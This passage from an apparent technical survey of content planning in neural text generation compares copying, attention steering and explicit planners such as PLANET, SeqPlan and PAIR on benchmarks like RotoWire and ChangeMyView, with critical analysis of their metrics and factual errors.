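| Reinforcement | 48.3% | 10.4% | 48.1 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Variational | 96.5% | 74.0% | 61.1 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The effect figure can mislead on its own, because a model's text can change with the mask without matching the selected content. Soft selection scores well on this measure, but given a sentence about factory orders in September, the model produced headlines about consumer confidence in January and the jobless rate in March. The selector trained by reinforcement produced only about three distinct masks in 50 attempts on Gigaword, and they had little effect on its generator's output. Variational training did best on every measure except fluency,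 where it scored 0.74 against 0.83 for an encoder-decoder without a selector. Shen and colleagues call the loss tiny, though it amounts to nine more faulty headlines in every hundred. None of these measures directly checks whether each selected word appears in the text.

The researchers then generated one text per input from the most probable mask. Headlines from the model without a selector scored 35.9 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. Variational training with $\epsilon = 0$ scored 36.4 but kept 79% of the input words, which leaves little to control. Raising $\epsilon$ to a quarter of the input length cut the share to 24% and the score to 34.3. On Wikibio, the equivalent change cut BLEU-4 from 46.0 to 44.5, while the model without a selector scored 44.8. Biographies follow a pattern, so the right selection is easier to guess, but the model also depended more on that pattern.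 When the researchers removed a footballer's date of birth from the selection, the output still contained "(born)" with no date.

A further test shows how much an oracle plan can inflate a score. When $q$, which had seen the reference headline, chose the mask, ROUGE-1 rose from 34.3 to 56.7 with the same decoder and about the same number of selected words. This gain is far larger than the difference between any two reasonable training methods.

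All of these outputs are one sentence long. A single mask for the whole text is enough for a headline, which makes one point, but in a counter-argument of five or six sentences the selection has to change as the text goes on.

### PLANET: a plan vector for each sentence

*PLANET* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2022) makes planning a step within self-attention, through which a decoder draws on its own earlier output. The system is a modified BART that receives a statement, such as the title of a forum post, and an unordered set of keyphrases. Before each sentence, the decoder produces a marker token, and the network's internal state at that marker, a vector $s_j$ for sentence $j$, serves as the plan. The marker can attend to the earlier plans and sentences, and every word in the new sentence can attend to the marker. An added layer then lets each word attend to the keyphrases. This layer again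 forms a weighted average, so PLANET never selects a single keyphrase.

Nothing so far would make $s_j$ hold a plan, and two extra training losses are meant to ensure that it does. One asks a small network to predict the content words of sentence $j$ from $s_j$ alone, ignoring their order (a *bag of words*). If $B_j$ is the bag of sentence $j$, training minimizes this sum, averaged over the sentences of the text:

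$$-\sum_{v \in B_j} \log p(v \mid s_j)$$

The other is a contrastive loss, which trains the model to score coherent texts above incoherent ones. For each human-written text, the program makes four damaged versions. It shuffles the sentences, replaces half of them with random ones, substitutes the reply to a different input, or blanks out 20% of the words related to keyphrases and has BART fill the gaps. If the original receives a coherence score $r^+$ between 0 and 1 and the damaged versions receive $r^-_k$, the loss is:

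$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\max\big(0,\; 0.5 + r^-_k - r^+\big)$$

It reaches zero once the original leads each damaged version by at least 0.5.

The bags of words give a reader a rough view of the plan. For one sentence in a reply about free speech, the predicted bag was *internet, easy*, and the sentence was about how the internet had made it clearer that "you could use it any way you wanted". But removing *internet* from the bag would not change the sentence, because the decoder writes from $s_j$, not from the bag. Since a person can't edit the plan, it is not fully explicit.

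### How PLANET compared with its baselines

Hu and colleagues tested the system on replies from ChangeMyView, averaging 117 words, and on opinion articles from the *New York Times*, averaging 198. The inputs contained an average of 16 to 21 keyphrases, which they extracted from the human-written text. So most of the content had already been selected, and the model's main job was to order and phrase it.

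The concatenation baseline is a BART model that receives the same keyphrases joined to the statement. SSPlaner predicts the content of the whole text before writing it. SepPlan uses one BART to assign keyphrases to sentences and another to write from that plan. Two weaker baselines, a retrieval system and an older planner without pre-training, scored below 20 on BLEU-2.

| System | BLEU-2, replies | BLEU-2, articles |
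|---|---|---|
| SepPlan | 32.38 | 31.20 |
| Concatenation baseline | 36.69 | 34.71 |
| SSPlaner | 36.92 | 35.04 |
| PLANET without contrastive loss | 38.39 | 36.41 |
| – also without the keyphrase layer | 37.66 | 35.91 |
| – also without the bag-of-words loss | 37.90 | 35.68 |
| PLANET | 38.55 | 36.79 |

The gain over the concatenation baseline is a little under two points on replies and a little over two on articles. The last two variants each remove one part from the version without contrastive loss. On replies, removing the bag-of-words loss lowers the score by half a point, leaving it 1.2 points above the baseline. The bag-of-words loss, the part of the design that most resembles planning, therefore accounts for less than half of a small gain on replies. It contributes rather more on articles.

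SepPlan's plans covered more than 95% of the keyphrases, yet its finished texts mentioned fewer keyphrases than those of any other system in that comparison. The second BART was trained on correct plans, and it did not reliably follow the ones it received from the first.

Hu and colleagues also report that PLANET got the highest coherence scores from an automatic classifier. This is weak evidence, because the classifier was trained to tell original texts from shuffled ones, and PLANET's contrastive loss also uses shuffled texts, so PLANET was trained for much the same thing the classifier measures. The classifier was also right only 73% of the time on forum replies.

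The human ratings are more useful. Three judges scored 50 outputs per task from 1 to 5, and the only baseline they rated was the concatenation model. PLANET raised coherence from 2.47 to 2.89 on replies and from 3.19 to 3.47 on articles. The judges ranked its text top in 33% of evaluations of replies and 37% of evaluations of articles, compared with 21% and 16% for the baseline. Without the contrastive loss, PLANET still scored 2.83 on replies, which is nearly all of the gain in coherence. On articles, that version scored 3.27, barely above the baseline, so most of the improvement there came from the contrastive training on damaged texts. The judges agreed only moderately, with scores from 0.34 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences of a tenth of a point mean little with only 50 texts per task.

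Hu and colleagues object that DYPLOC encodes content items separately and so doesn't fully consider how the items interact. The objection is reasonable, but they didn't test it by including DYPLOC among PLANET's baselines. The published scores don't test it either. PLANET scored higher on forum replies, with 38.55 to DYPLOC's 32.60, but it received whole phrases from the reference, while DYPLOC received entities and single concept words.

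### Turning attention up as the text grows

More recent work mostly leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the attention scores while the model writes. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* notes that multiplying a position's exponentiated score by a number $m$ is the same as adding $\log m$ to the score. The masks in Select and Attend are the special case where $m$ is 0 or 1, and other methods use values in between or above. Most of these other methods aim to make a model follow its instructions. According to *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), PASTA reduces attention to everything except the instruction in selected heads, while SpotLight adds enough bias in all heads to give the instruction a minimum share of attention. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) objects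 that PASTA needs hundreds to thousands of examples to find the right heads and that SpotLight slows generation. It proposes adjusting the strength of the intervention at every step to protect the quality of the text.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *LaPA²*, deal with length directly. They study control prefixes, which are words such as "Very positive:" or learned vectors placed before the prompt. If all positions had equal scores, a prefix of $k$ tokens in a sequence of $\ell$ would get a share $k/\ell$ of the attention, which shrinks as the text grows. LaPA² adds $c\log(\ell/k)$ to the score of each prefix token, where $c$ is a constant chosen for each method. With $r = \ell/k$, the share becomes:

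$$\frac{r^{c}}{r^{c} + r - 1}$$

For a prefix of four tokens and $c = 1/2$, the prefix's share of attention rises from 4% to 17% at 100 tokens, and from 1% to 9% at 400 tokens. The share still falls as the text gets longer, but more slowly. With $c = 1$, it would level off at about half of all attention.

Yang and colleagues added this to six existing control methods and generated texts of 64 to 512 tokens. The table shows how often a classifier detected the requested sentiment in texts by GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

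| Method | Accuracy, 64 tokens | Accuracy, 512 tokens | 512 tokens with LaPA² | Perplexity at 512, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prefix | 67.5% | 64.6% | 73.3% | 23.7, 35.7 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.7% | 79.1% | 82.7% | 21.9, 32.2 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.1% | 89.1% | 94.3% | 21.7, 33.7 |

Across sentiment and topic control, accuracy improved in 29 of 30 combinations of method and length. Perplexity rose by about 50%, although Yang and colleagues describe the rise as moderate. Even so, human annotators rated the texts about the same for fluency, and about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale for matching the requested attribute. In one configuration, a plain prefix on the topic task, the texts became much more repetitive, which accuracy does not measure. The share of distinct three-word sequences at 512 tokens fell from 0.56 to 0.37.

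Only part of the Air-Decoding gain came from stronger attention to the prefix, because LaPA² also strengthened attention to the prompt for that method. In a separate test at 256 tokens, strengthening attention to the prefix alone raised sentiment accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4% and left perplexity unchanged. Strengthening attention to the prompt as well raised accuracy to 98.1% but increased perplexity. For the plain prefix, the entire gain came from strengthening attention to the prefix alone.

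Tests on larger models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, raise doubts about how closely attention is related to control. The task was to continue toxic openings without toxicity, and LaPA² lowered the toxicity score in every setting, usually by one to four points out of 100. But with two of the three methods tested, toxicity did not rise with length even without LaPA². On LLaMA-2 7B, one of them scored 39.3 at 64 tokens and 37.6 at 512, although attention to its prefix fell steadily. The influence of the toxic opening may also have faded, hiding a real loss of control, but falling attention alone does not prove that control was lost. Strengthening attention can also increase toxicity if it is applied to the wrong text. When Yang and colleagues boosted attention to the toxic prompts as well as the prefix, toxicity in one method rose from 27 to 35.

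The longest outputs had 512 tokens, and Yang and colleagues leave texts of more than 2,000 tokens for future work. Sentiment and toxicity are also easier to control than an argument, because the same instruction applies to every sentence. To write the climate-change reply this way, the program would have to increase attention to the fossil fuel item for the opening, then to the deaths, then to the consequences. LaPA² would need a planner to decide when to switch.

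## Copying and planning compared on basketball reports

Sports reports are easier to check than arguments because a program can test whether a sentence is true against a table that contains every score. A system must also choose which of hundreds of numbers to include in a short text. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tried both copying and explicit planning on the same collection of basketball reports.

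### RotoWire and its three measures

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, which pairs 4,853 professionally written reports on NBA games with the statistics of each game. The content items here are records, each with a type, an entity and a value, such as *points, Russell Westbrook, 50*. An average game has 628 records and an average report has 337 words, so the writer leaves out most of the records.

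To score a system's output, Wiseman and colleagues trained a second program to pull facts back out of a text. It finds pairs of names and values within a sentence and predicts how they are related. From "Isaiah Thomas scored 23 points" it should extract the record *points, Isaiah Thomas, 23*. Three measures use these extracted facts:

- *Relation generation* is the share of the system's facts that are in the table.
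- *Content selection* compares the system's facts with those in the human-written report. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the human writer also gave, and recall is the share of the human writer's facts that the system gave.
- *Content ordering* counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbours that separate the two sequences of facts. Dividing by the length and subtracting from one gives a score that is higher for better matches.

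Suppose a human writer gives Thomas's points, Thomas's assists, Olynyk's points and Olynyk's rebounds. A system correctly gives Thomas's points, Olynyk's points, Thomas's assists and Turner's rebounds. Relation generation is 100% because all four facts are true. Selection has a precision and recall of 75% because three of the four facts match the writer's. Ordering is 50% because it takes one swap and one substitution to turn one list of four into the other.

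The extraction program missed about 40% of the facts it should have found (a later version missed about 20%), and it looks only for names and values. A sentence about a win "in front of their home crowd" can therefore be false without lowering any score. In *Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2018) labelled the facts in 20 human-written RotoWire reports by hand. They found 61.2% of the facts in the table and could infer another 11.7% from it, but the remaining 27.1% had no support there. A network trained on these reports also learns to add claims it has no data for.

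### What copying secures

The usual model for this task in 2017 was an encoder-decoder with attention and a copy mechanism. The best-known version comes from work on summarizing news. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a pointer-generator network, which mixes two ways of producing the next word $w$:

$$P(w) = g_t\,V_t(w) + (1-g_t)\,A_t(w)$$

$V_t(w)$ is the vocabulary probability of the word $w$ at step $t$, and $A_t(w)$ is the total attention on the input positions where the word occurs. The network recomputes the generation probability $g_t$ at each step to set the balance between generating words from the vocabulary and copying them from the input.

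Suppose the generation probability is 0.3, the vocabulary probability of "Boston" is 0.01 and the attention on "Boston" in the input is 0.6. The probability of writing "Boston" is then 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.003 + 0.42 = 0.423, nearly all of which comes from copying. The network can also copy a name that is missing from the vocabulary, even though the name's vocabulary probability is zero.

Copying had a large effect on names and rare words. For an article about Nigeria's newly elected president, See and colleagues' model without copying put unknown-word placeholders where the name Muhammadu Buhari belonged. It also turned a promise to "thwart criminals" into one to "destabilize nigeria's economy". The pointer-generator got both right, and copying raised ROUGE-1 from 31.3 to 36.4 across the test set.

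The network still repeated itself, so See and colleagues added *coverage*, a running total of the attention each input word has received. The network uses this total in computing where to attend next, and training penalizes attending to the same words again. Repetition almost disappeared, and ROUGE-1 rose to 39.5. Coverage records what the text has already used, but not what should come next. Using the article's first three sentences as the summary scored 40.3, slightly more than the best of these models, so copying had not solved the problem of selecting content.

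In RotoWire, a model copies only the values of records, such as "Boston" or "23". Wiseman and colleagues tried two versions. In *joint copying*, the model chooses each word from a single distribution over the vocabulary and the values. In *conditional copying*, it first chooses whether to copy, and if so, it chooses from the values alone. On the development set, 47% of the extracted facts were true with joint copying and 71% with conditional copying. The gap nearly disappeared when *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018) reran both on corrected data with corrected scoring code, and got 76% with joint copying and 75% with conditional copying.

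One report generated with conditional copying gives the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets the same win-loss record, says that "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets", and credits James Harden, who played for Houston, with leading the Jazz. Copying makes it likely that a name is spelled correctly and that a number appears somewhere in the table, but it doesn't ensure that the name and number belong together. The model also chose facts poorly on the test set, where it included only 27% of the facts that the human writers gave, and only 22% of its own facts matched theirs.

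### Over-copying

In summarization, where the input is already prose, a model can avoid wording errors by copying whole sentences. See and colleagues found that their final model copied 35% of its sentences whole, compared with 1.3% in the human-written summaries. The model's average probability of generating a word rather than copying it was about 0.53 by the end of training but only 0.17 at test time. They suspect the difference comes from teacher forcing, which the model has only in training.

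*Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) reports similar behaviour, with 30% of sentences unchanged. Copying didn't keep the summaries accurate either. Most annotators found factual errors in 8 of 100 summaries, and 22 contained incomplete sentences. One summary left out the middle of a sentence about the video game *Space Invaders*, producing the false claim that the game "was developed in japan's corridors of power" using only words from the article.

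A system has less scope to over-copy from a table, because it must still write a sentence around a copied "23". Over-copying is likely to matter more for systems that force whole phrases into the text and for current models trained to copy from their sources.

### Three ways to plan a report

Puduppully and colleagues' 2018 system plans record by record. A gate first adjusts the vector for each record in the light of the others, since a player's rebounds are more worth mentioning if the same player scored heavily. A *pointer network* then uses attention to pick one record at a time instead of blending them. If $r$ is the table and $z$ the plan, the probability of a plan is:

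$$p(z \mid r) = \prod_k p(z_k \mid z_{<k}, r)$$

The plan for a Celtics victory might begin *Boston, Celtics, 105, Indiana, Pacers, 99*, continue with the Pacers' shooting percentages and later list Isaiah Thomas's 23 points. A second network writes the report from this plan and can attend to and copy from only the records in it. The mask in *Select and Attend* restricted the decoder similarly, but the plan also fixes the order of the records. The researchers extracted plans from the human-written reports for training, but the system has to predict its own plans at test time.

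*Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Puduppully and Lapata, 2021) plans by paragraph. The program lists candidate *paragraph plans*, most about a single player, team or event, and some about a pair. Each contains all the statistics for its subject, written out as labels and values. A pointer network chooses a sequence of candidates, called the macro plan, and a separate encoder-decoder with copying turns the whole sequence into a report. For one baseball game, the plan for the human-written report starts with the pitcher Brad Keller, moves to Keller with an opposing batter and the two teams, returns to Keller, and then covers four of the winning team's batters. A person could read or rearrange such a plan in seconds. But it specifies only the subject of each paragraph, so the program still has to select the facts through attention.

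Keller's name appears alone twice in that plan. The human writer's first paragraph praises the pitcher's recent form, and the third gives the figures for the game. A planner that finishes before the writing starts can't know which of these the first paragraph will use. Puduppully, Fu and Lapata (2022), in *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, therefore alternate the two steps. Their system, SeqPlan, picks a paragraph plan $z^t$, writes the paragraph $y^t$, and picks the next plan with both in view. With $E$ as the set of candidates, the model is:

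$$p(y, z \mid E) = \prod_t p(z^t \mid y^{<t}, z^{<t}, E)\; p(y^t \mid y^{<t}, z^{\le t}, E)$$

Letting the text inform the plan loosens the one-way pipeline of the 1990s, although the system still can't revise a finished paragraph. During training, a helper network infers the plan behind each human-written paragraph from its text, as in the variational version of *Select and Attend*. Oracle plans, which are extracted from the reports, guide the helper. The writing network also receives many oracle plans at first and gradually more of the system's own, which prepares it for mistakes in the plans it gets at test time.

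### Scores on basketball and baseball

Puduppully and colleagues' 2022 comparison also covers MLB, a collection of about 26,300 reports on Major League Baseball games. These reports are longer, at about 540 words and 15 paragraphs each, and their input includes a play-by-play record. The template system fills in stock sentences. For basketball, it gives the result, one line of statistics for each of the six highest scorers, and a closing sentence.

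Two of the other systems have no explicit plan but use more elaborate attention than the basic copying model. *Entity attention* keeps a vector for each player and team and updates it as it generates the text. *Hierarchical attention* weights both the entities and the records within each entity.

In the tables, "true" is the share of extracted facts that are in the game data, and "selection" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last two columns are human counts of supported and contradicted facts per sentence.

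**RotoWire**

| System | True | Selection | Ordering | BLEU | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 99.9% | 36.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 | 7.57 | 0.08 |
| Attention with copying | 82.6% | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 3.92 | 0.91 |
| Hierarchical attention | 89.5% | 31.7 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 5.08 | 0.67 |
| Entity attention | 91.7% | 40.5 | 16.6 | 16.1 | – | – |
| Record plan (2018) | 87.6% | 36.2 | 15.8 | 16.5 | – | – |
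| Macro plan (2021) | 97.6% | 42.9 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 4.00 | 0.27 |
| SeqPlan (2022) | 97.6% | 39.9 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 4.84 | 0.17 |
| Human writers | – | – | – | – | 3.63 | 0.07 |

**MLB**

| System | True | Selection | Ordering | BLEU | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 99.9% | 31.0 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 4.21 | 0.04 |
| Attention with copying | 91.3% | 33.0 | 17.1 | 9.7 | 3.42 | 0.72 |
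| Entity attention | 81.1% | 44.8 | 20.7 | 11.5 | 3.71 | 0.73 |
| Record plan (2018) | 81.3% | 44.3 | 21.9 | 9.7 | – | – |
| Macro plan (2021) | 94.4% | 46.8 | 21.8 | 12.6 | 3.76 | 0.25 |
| SeqPlan (2022) | 95.9% | 47.8 | 22.7 | 14.3 | 3.68 | 0.19 |
| Human writers | – | – | – | – | 3.59 | 0.14 |

The human count for entity attention comes from Puduppully and Lapata's study. All these automatic scores count a repeated fact each time it appears. The 2017 and 2018 papers counted it once, which inflated the scores of repetitive systems, so their figures aren't comparable with these.

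The improvement over basic copying is large. Among the facts that raters could check in the RotoWire reports, about one in five contradicted the game data with attention and copying, compared with about one in thirty with SeqPlan. Raters also found SeqPlan's reports more coherent, scoring them 20.7 on RotoWire on a scale from −100 to 100, against −14.7 for attention with copying and 40.7 for the human writers. The studies were small. The fact counts used four sentences from each of 20 reports per dataset, and raters ignored claims that the data neither supported nor contradicted. The differences between SeqPlan and the macro planner in contradicted facts and coherence were not statistically significant.

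The evidence for the record planner is much weaker. In a separate human study in 2018, its sentences had 0.90 contradicted facts on average, compared with 1.09 for Wiseman and colleagues' best model. On RotoWire, entity attention, which uses no explicit plan, beat the record planner on every measure except BLEU. On baseball, the record planner chose facts better than plain attention with copying but got more of them wrong. So explicit planning does not beat attention in general, and the size of the plan's units seems to matter a great deal. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) reports better RotoWire scores than the record planner's, from a system that also rewards the decoder for using accurate information from the table, but the system still made factual mistakes.

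SeqPlan outperforms the macro planner most clearly when training data is scarce. When the models were trained on a tenth of the RotoWire reports, 92.1% of the facts extracted from SeqPlan's output were true, compared with 47.1% for the macro planner. With a tenth of the MLB reports, the figures were 85.7% and 57.5%. Puduppully and colleagues attribute this to SeqPlan generating text more directly from its plan. It writes each paragraph from one paragraph plan, whereas the macro planner's second network must learn from examples which part of a long plan belongs to which paragraph.

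### Where templates still won

On both datasets, templates had the highest share of true facts and, among the systems, the fewest contradictions, though the difference from SeqPlan in contradictions was not statistically significant. They also included about as many of the human writers' facts as the best planners did, with a selection recall on RotoWire of 57.7%, against 57.8% for the macro planner and 57.4% for SeqPlan. On baseball, their recall was 55.2%, slightly above both planners. Choosing the six highest scorers is a crude rule, but it predicts much of what a basketball reporter will mention.

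The templates do worse because they include too many facts and always arrange them the same way. Their RotoWire sentences contain about twice as many facts as human writers' sentences, and raters gave them −55.3 for coherence. A fixed rule also can't detect when a low scorer decided the game.

The accuracy figure needs correcting because the extraction measure ignores a false claim in the templates. Every RotoWire template report ends with the claim that one team will next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other will travel to play the Bulls, which is wrong for nearly every game. A different program that looks for wrong names and numbers found about three wrong names per template report. It found 4.6 for the macro planner and 6.6 for SeqPlan, mostly in sentences about upcoming games that are not in the table. The templates made almost no errors in numbers (0.08 per report), while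 the two planners made between two and three. For a plain bulletin of scores, a template without its last sentence would still be the safest of these systems.

### Did the gains come from planning?

These systems differ in more than their plans, so comparing versions of one system with parts removed gives better evidence. In Puduppully and colleagues' tests on the development set, 75.1% of the facts generated by the version with only attention and copying were true. Adding a gate that weighs records raised the share to 80.6%, adding the planner instead raised it to 84.9%, and adding both raised it to 87.5%. Recall of the human writers' facts was 32.7% for the base version, 35.2% with the gate, 44.7% with the planner and 51.2% with both. All four versions copy in the same way, so copying can't explain the improvement, and the planner contributed more than the gate.

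They also gave the writing network an oracle plan, taken from a human writer's report. Selection recall rose to 85.8% and ordering from 18.6 to 78.5, but these gains are partly circular because both measures compare the output with that same report. The share of true facts, which doesn't depend on the human report, rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. About one fact in nine was still wrong, and most of those errors must have arisen in the realization. A sample report from the record planner contains this kind of mistake, "the Warriors (6-6)", although 6–6 was the Celtics' record and the Warriors had won ten games and lost two.

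To test the macro planner, Puduppully and Lapata removed the planning stage and gave the writing network the game data in a fixed order. On RotoWire, the share of true facts fell from 97.6% to 81.3%, about the level of the older copying model, and the selection score fell from 42.9 to 28.1. On baseball, the share of true facts fell only from 94.4% to 92.7%, the selection score fell from 46.8 to 42.2, and ordering did not change. Planning therefore improved accuracy nearly ten times as much on the shorter basketball reports, although Puduppully and Lapata conclude that macro planning has more to offer for longer texts.

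MLB has almost seven times as many training reports, so the version without a plan may have learned more on its own. The comparison is also slightly uneven because that version received reduced input (for basketball, the two teams and the four best players), while the planner could choose from everyone.

When SeqPlan picked its paragraph plans at random in an ablation, the share of true facts on RotoWire fell to 80.2% and the selection score to 18.9. The system therefore has to choose suitable plans, as well as divide the data into paragraph-sized pieces. Training the planner and the writing network separately lowered the selection score by only one point on RotoWire and about two on baseball, so joint training explains little of the result.

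Some of the BLEU differences come from length. The macro planner wrote short opening paragraphs on RotoWire, which lowered its score. With a control for paragraph length, its BLEU rose from 15.5 to 16.5, just above SeqPlan's, while its selection score fell.

The macro planner's writing network followed its plans closely, whereas SepPlan's second network often failed to use the keyphrases in its plan. Puduppully and Lapata worked out the plan behind each generated RotoWire report and compared it with the plan the network had received. Agreement on entities and their order was over 98%, but the comparison did not cover the numbers in the reports. They suggest that a person could also control the report by writing a plan by hand, though they don't report testing this.

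Many of the remaining errors come from attention within the plan. A baseball plan averages about 3,100 tokens, and in one report the network named Alan Embree, who pitched in the next play, as the pitcher instead of Joe Blanton. In a basketball report, it gave the Lakers their opponents' three-point percentage of 30 instead of their own 24. Plain copying produced the same mismatches over a larger set of records. For comparisons, Nie and colleagues instead use a program that calculates differences and maximum values before the network starts to write.

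### Current models

The three planners are small recurrent networks trained only on the sports reports. Puduppully and colleagues left using pre-trained models such as BART for future work, so their results can't show whether a current language model, which already writes well and can take in a whole table, needs a separate planner. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025) notes that pre-trained models such as mT5 do very well on table-to-text tasks after fine-tuning, which suggests that some of the planners' advantage may have depended on the weakness of the networks that wrote the text.

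Developers still add structure. *Tree-of-Text* (2026) proposes a tree-based method of prompting a model to write about sports tables, and uses a later version of RotoWire. *EpiNarrate* (2026), a system that writes about epidemic projections, first generates facts and then keeps the interesting ones. A grammar of permitted comparisons prevents it from contrasting figures that don't belong together. But including such a step doesn't show that a system needs it. A direct test would give one current model the same tables with and without a plan and have people count the statements that the tables contradict. The baseball results suggest that the plan might improve the choice of facts more than their accuracy.

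## Fixing phrases at planned positions: PAIR

The basketball planners copied only names and numbers, and the network generated all the other words. A stricter kind of hard copying forces whole phrases into the text at chosen places. *PAIR* (Hua and Wang, 2020) combines this with an explicit plan, and was tested on replies from ChangeMyView and on opinion articles and news reports from the *New York Times*. BERT makes the plan and BART writes the text. Both networks are pre-trained, so a weak writing network is less likely to explain the results.

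### From keyphrases to a template

Like PLANET, PAIR starts from a prompt and an unordered set of keyphrases from the human-written text. A program picked noun and verb phrases of up to ten tokens with at least one word typical of the topic. A forum reply came with about 21 keyphrases, which covered 30% of its content words.

The planner reads the prompt and the keyphrases together, then outputs the keyphrases in a new order, with a marker at the end of each sentence. It can use only the supplied phrases, each at most once. For each token it also predicts a position from 0 to 127, counted from the start of the sentence. The position of the end marker sets the sentence's length. A correction step rejoins phrases that the predicted positions split and moves any phrase whose position contradicts the planned order.

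The program turns this plan into a template, with the keyphrases at their positions and a mask at every other position. In Hua and Wang's main example, the prompt is the claim that Donald Trump is a communist, and part of the plan covers three sentences:

| Planned phrases and positions | Draft | Refined text |
|---|---|---|
| *a communist* (3), *begin with* (8), *coherent ideology* (15) | "Well call him a communist … coherent ideology to begin with." | "To call him a communist … coherent ideology in the first place." |
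| none (length 4) | "Which is unlikely." | "He does not." |
| *no evidence* (2), *any coherent* (8), *held beliefs* (12), *any topic* (15) | "There is no evidence to suggest …" | "There is no evidence whatsoever …" |

BART receives the prompt, the ordered keyphrases and the template. Filling the template's gaps resembles its pre-training on damaged documents. However, BART writes the whole text from left to right, so it can replace three masks with two words or five.

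### Forcing the phrases

When the decoder reaches a position that the plan gives to a keyphrase, it must copy the phrase unless the phrase appeared in the previous five tokens. This exception lets a phrase come slightly early without being repeated. Copying is a rule here, whereas the pointer-generator network gave it a probability that other words could outweigh. The positions are still approximate. Counting words and punctuation marks from zero, *coherent ideology* starts at position 16 in the refined text instead of the planned 15, though all four phrases in the third sentence are exactly where the plan put them.

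Methods for forcing words into an output predate PAIR. In *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, Papay and Klinger (2026) define constrained decoding as allowing a system to produce only texts that meet a formal condition, such as containing certain words. Grid beam search, a well-known method from *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (2017), ranks partial sentences only against others that contain the same number of required tokens. Hua and Wang object that constrained decoding depends too heavily on the few words around each forced word, which makes the text less fluent. Papay and Klinger found that grid beam search also tends to leave rarer required words until last, so word frequency influences the order. PAIR avoids this because its plan sets the order, and BART receives all the phrases before it starts generating text.

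### Revising the draft

PAIR runs the generator five times. Each time it samples three complete texts and keeps the one that GPT-2 finds most probable. It then masks the words BART was least confident about and uses the result as the next template. If $|y|$ is the length of the text and $r$ the number of the pass, the number of masked tokens is:

$$n = |y|\left(1 - \frac{r}{5}\right)$$

BART rewrites 80% of the first draft, then 60%, 40% and 20%. In the example, this changed the second sentence from "Which is unlikely" to "He does not". That sentence makes the reply's central claim, and the plan contained no phrase for it, so BART determined both the claim and how strongly it was stated.

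Judges preferred the refined text to the first draft in 52.7% of comparisons on arguments and the draft in 33.3%, with the rest ties. On opinion articles, the figures were 52.7% and 30.7%. But the revisions also changed meanings. Hua and Wang's conference slides list frequent substitutions, including "Feb" to "Jan", "more" to "less" and "can" to "cannot" in opinion articles. In one news sample, the human writer estimated a company's advertising spending at $30 million to $40 million. PAIR's draft put it at $20 million and the refined version at $10 million.

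Masked diffusion language models now use a similar procedure, starting from a fully masked text and filling many positions at once. *NAVIRA* (2026) connects them to Mask-Predict, a 2019 method that PAIR's masking schedule resembles. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, Yao (2026) found that masking doubtful tokens and predicting them again worked better than replacing them directly.

### Scores with the human writer's plan

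The main experiment used oracle plans. In the concatenation baseline, BART received the same keyphrases in no particular order. A version of PAIR without positions received the phrases for each sentence, in order, but started from a template made only of masks. The table shows BLEU-4 scores.

| System | Arguments | Opinion articles | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, prompt only | 0.76 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
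| BART, unordered keyphrases | 6.78 | 11.38 | 11.61 |
| PAIR without positions | 26.38 | 16.27 | 28.03 |
| PAIR, first draft | 34.09 | 22.17 | 33.48 |
| PAIR, refined | 36.09 | 23.12 | 34.37 |

These gains are far larger than PLANET's two points over its own concatenation baseline, but PAIR also received much more information. Its plan came from the reference and included the number of sentences the human wrote, their lengths and the position of each phrase. Placing a phrase of several words where the human writer put it makes matching word sequences likely, even if the two texts differ in their arguments.

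A sample reply about whether the EU needs its own army shows the effect. The human asked the other person to explain "the primary benefit of a military under the authority of EU institutions". PAIR's reply repeats those twelve words after "I don't see". The repeated passage contains nine matching four-word sequences, even though the human was asking what the benefit is and PAIR's reply expresses doubt that there is one.

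The METEOR scores, which depend less on word order, support this reading. Adding positions raised BLEU-4 by 9.7 points on arguments and 6.9 on opinion articles, but raised METEOR by only 1.7 and 0.4. Positions therefore mostly bring the output closer to the reference's word order. Telling the model which phrases belong in the same sentence raised both scores. On arguments, METEOR was 15.98 for the baseline and 31.64 for PAIR without positions.

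Copied phrases can also end up in a false statement. A human-written news report said that big marketers were moving work from larger advertising agencies to smaller, independent ones. PAIR's version kept the phrase "shift creative assignments" and both kinds of agency but reversed the direction of the move. The basketball systems had the same weakness.

### With predicted plans

When PAIR used its own planner, the advantage shrank. It still beat the baseline on METEOR in all three domains, but the two scored about the same on BLEU-4 for opinion articles. Hua and Wang found that the planner often put phrases in the wrong positions. Its plans for arguments were about as long as the human texts but averaged 8.6 sentences, compared with 5.6 in the human texts, which leaves less room for other words around each phrase.

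Recent theory helps explain why a wrong position does so much damage. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has to produce a correct answer $Y^*$ while a program blocks all tokens that break a constraint. If $Y^*$ satisfies the constraint, its probability becomes:

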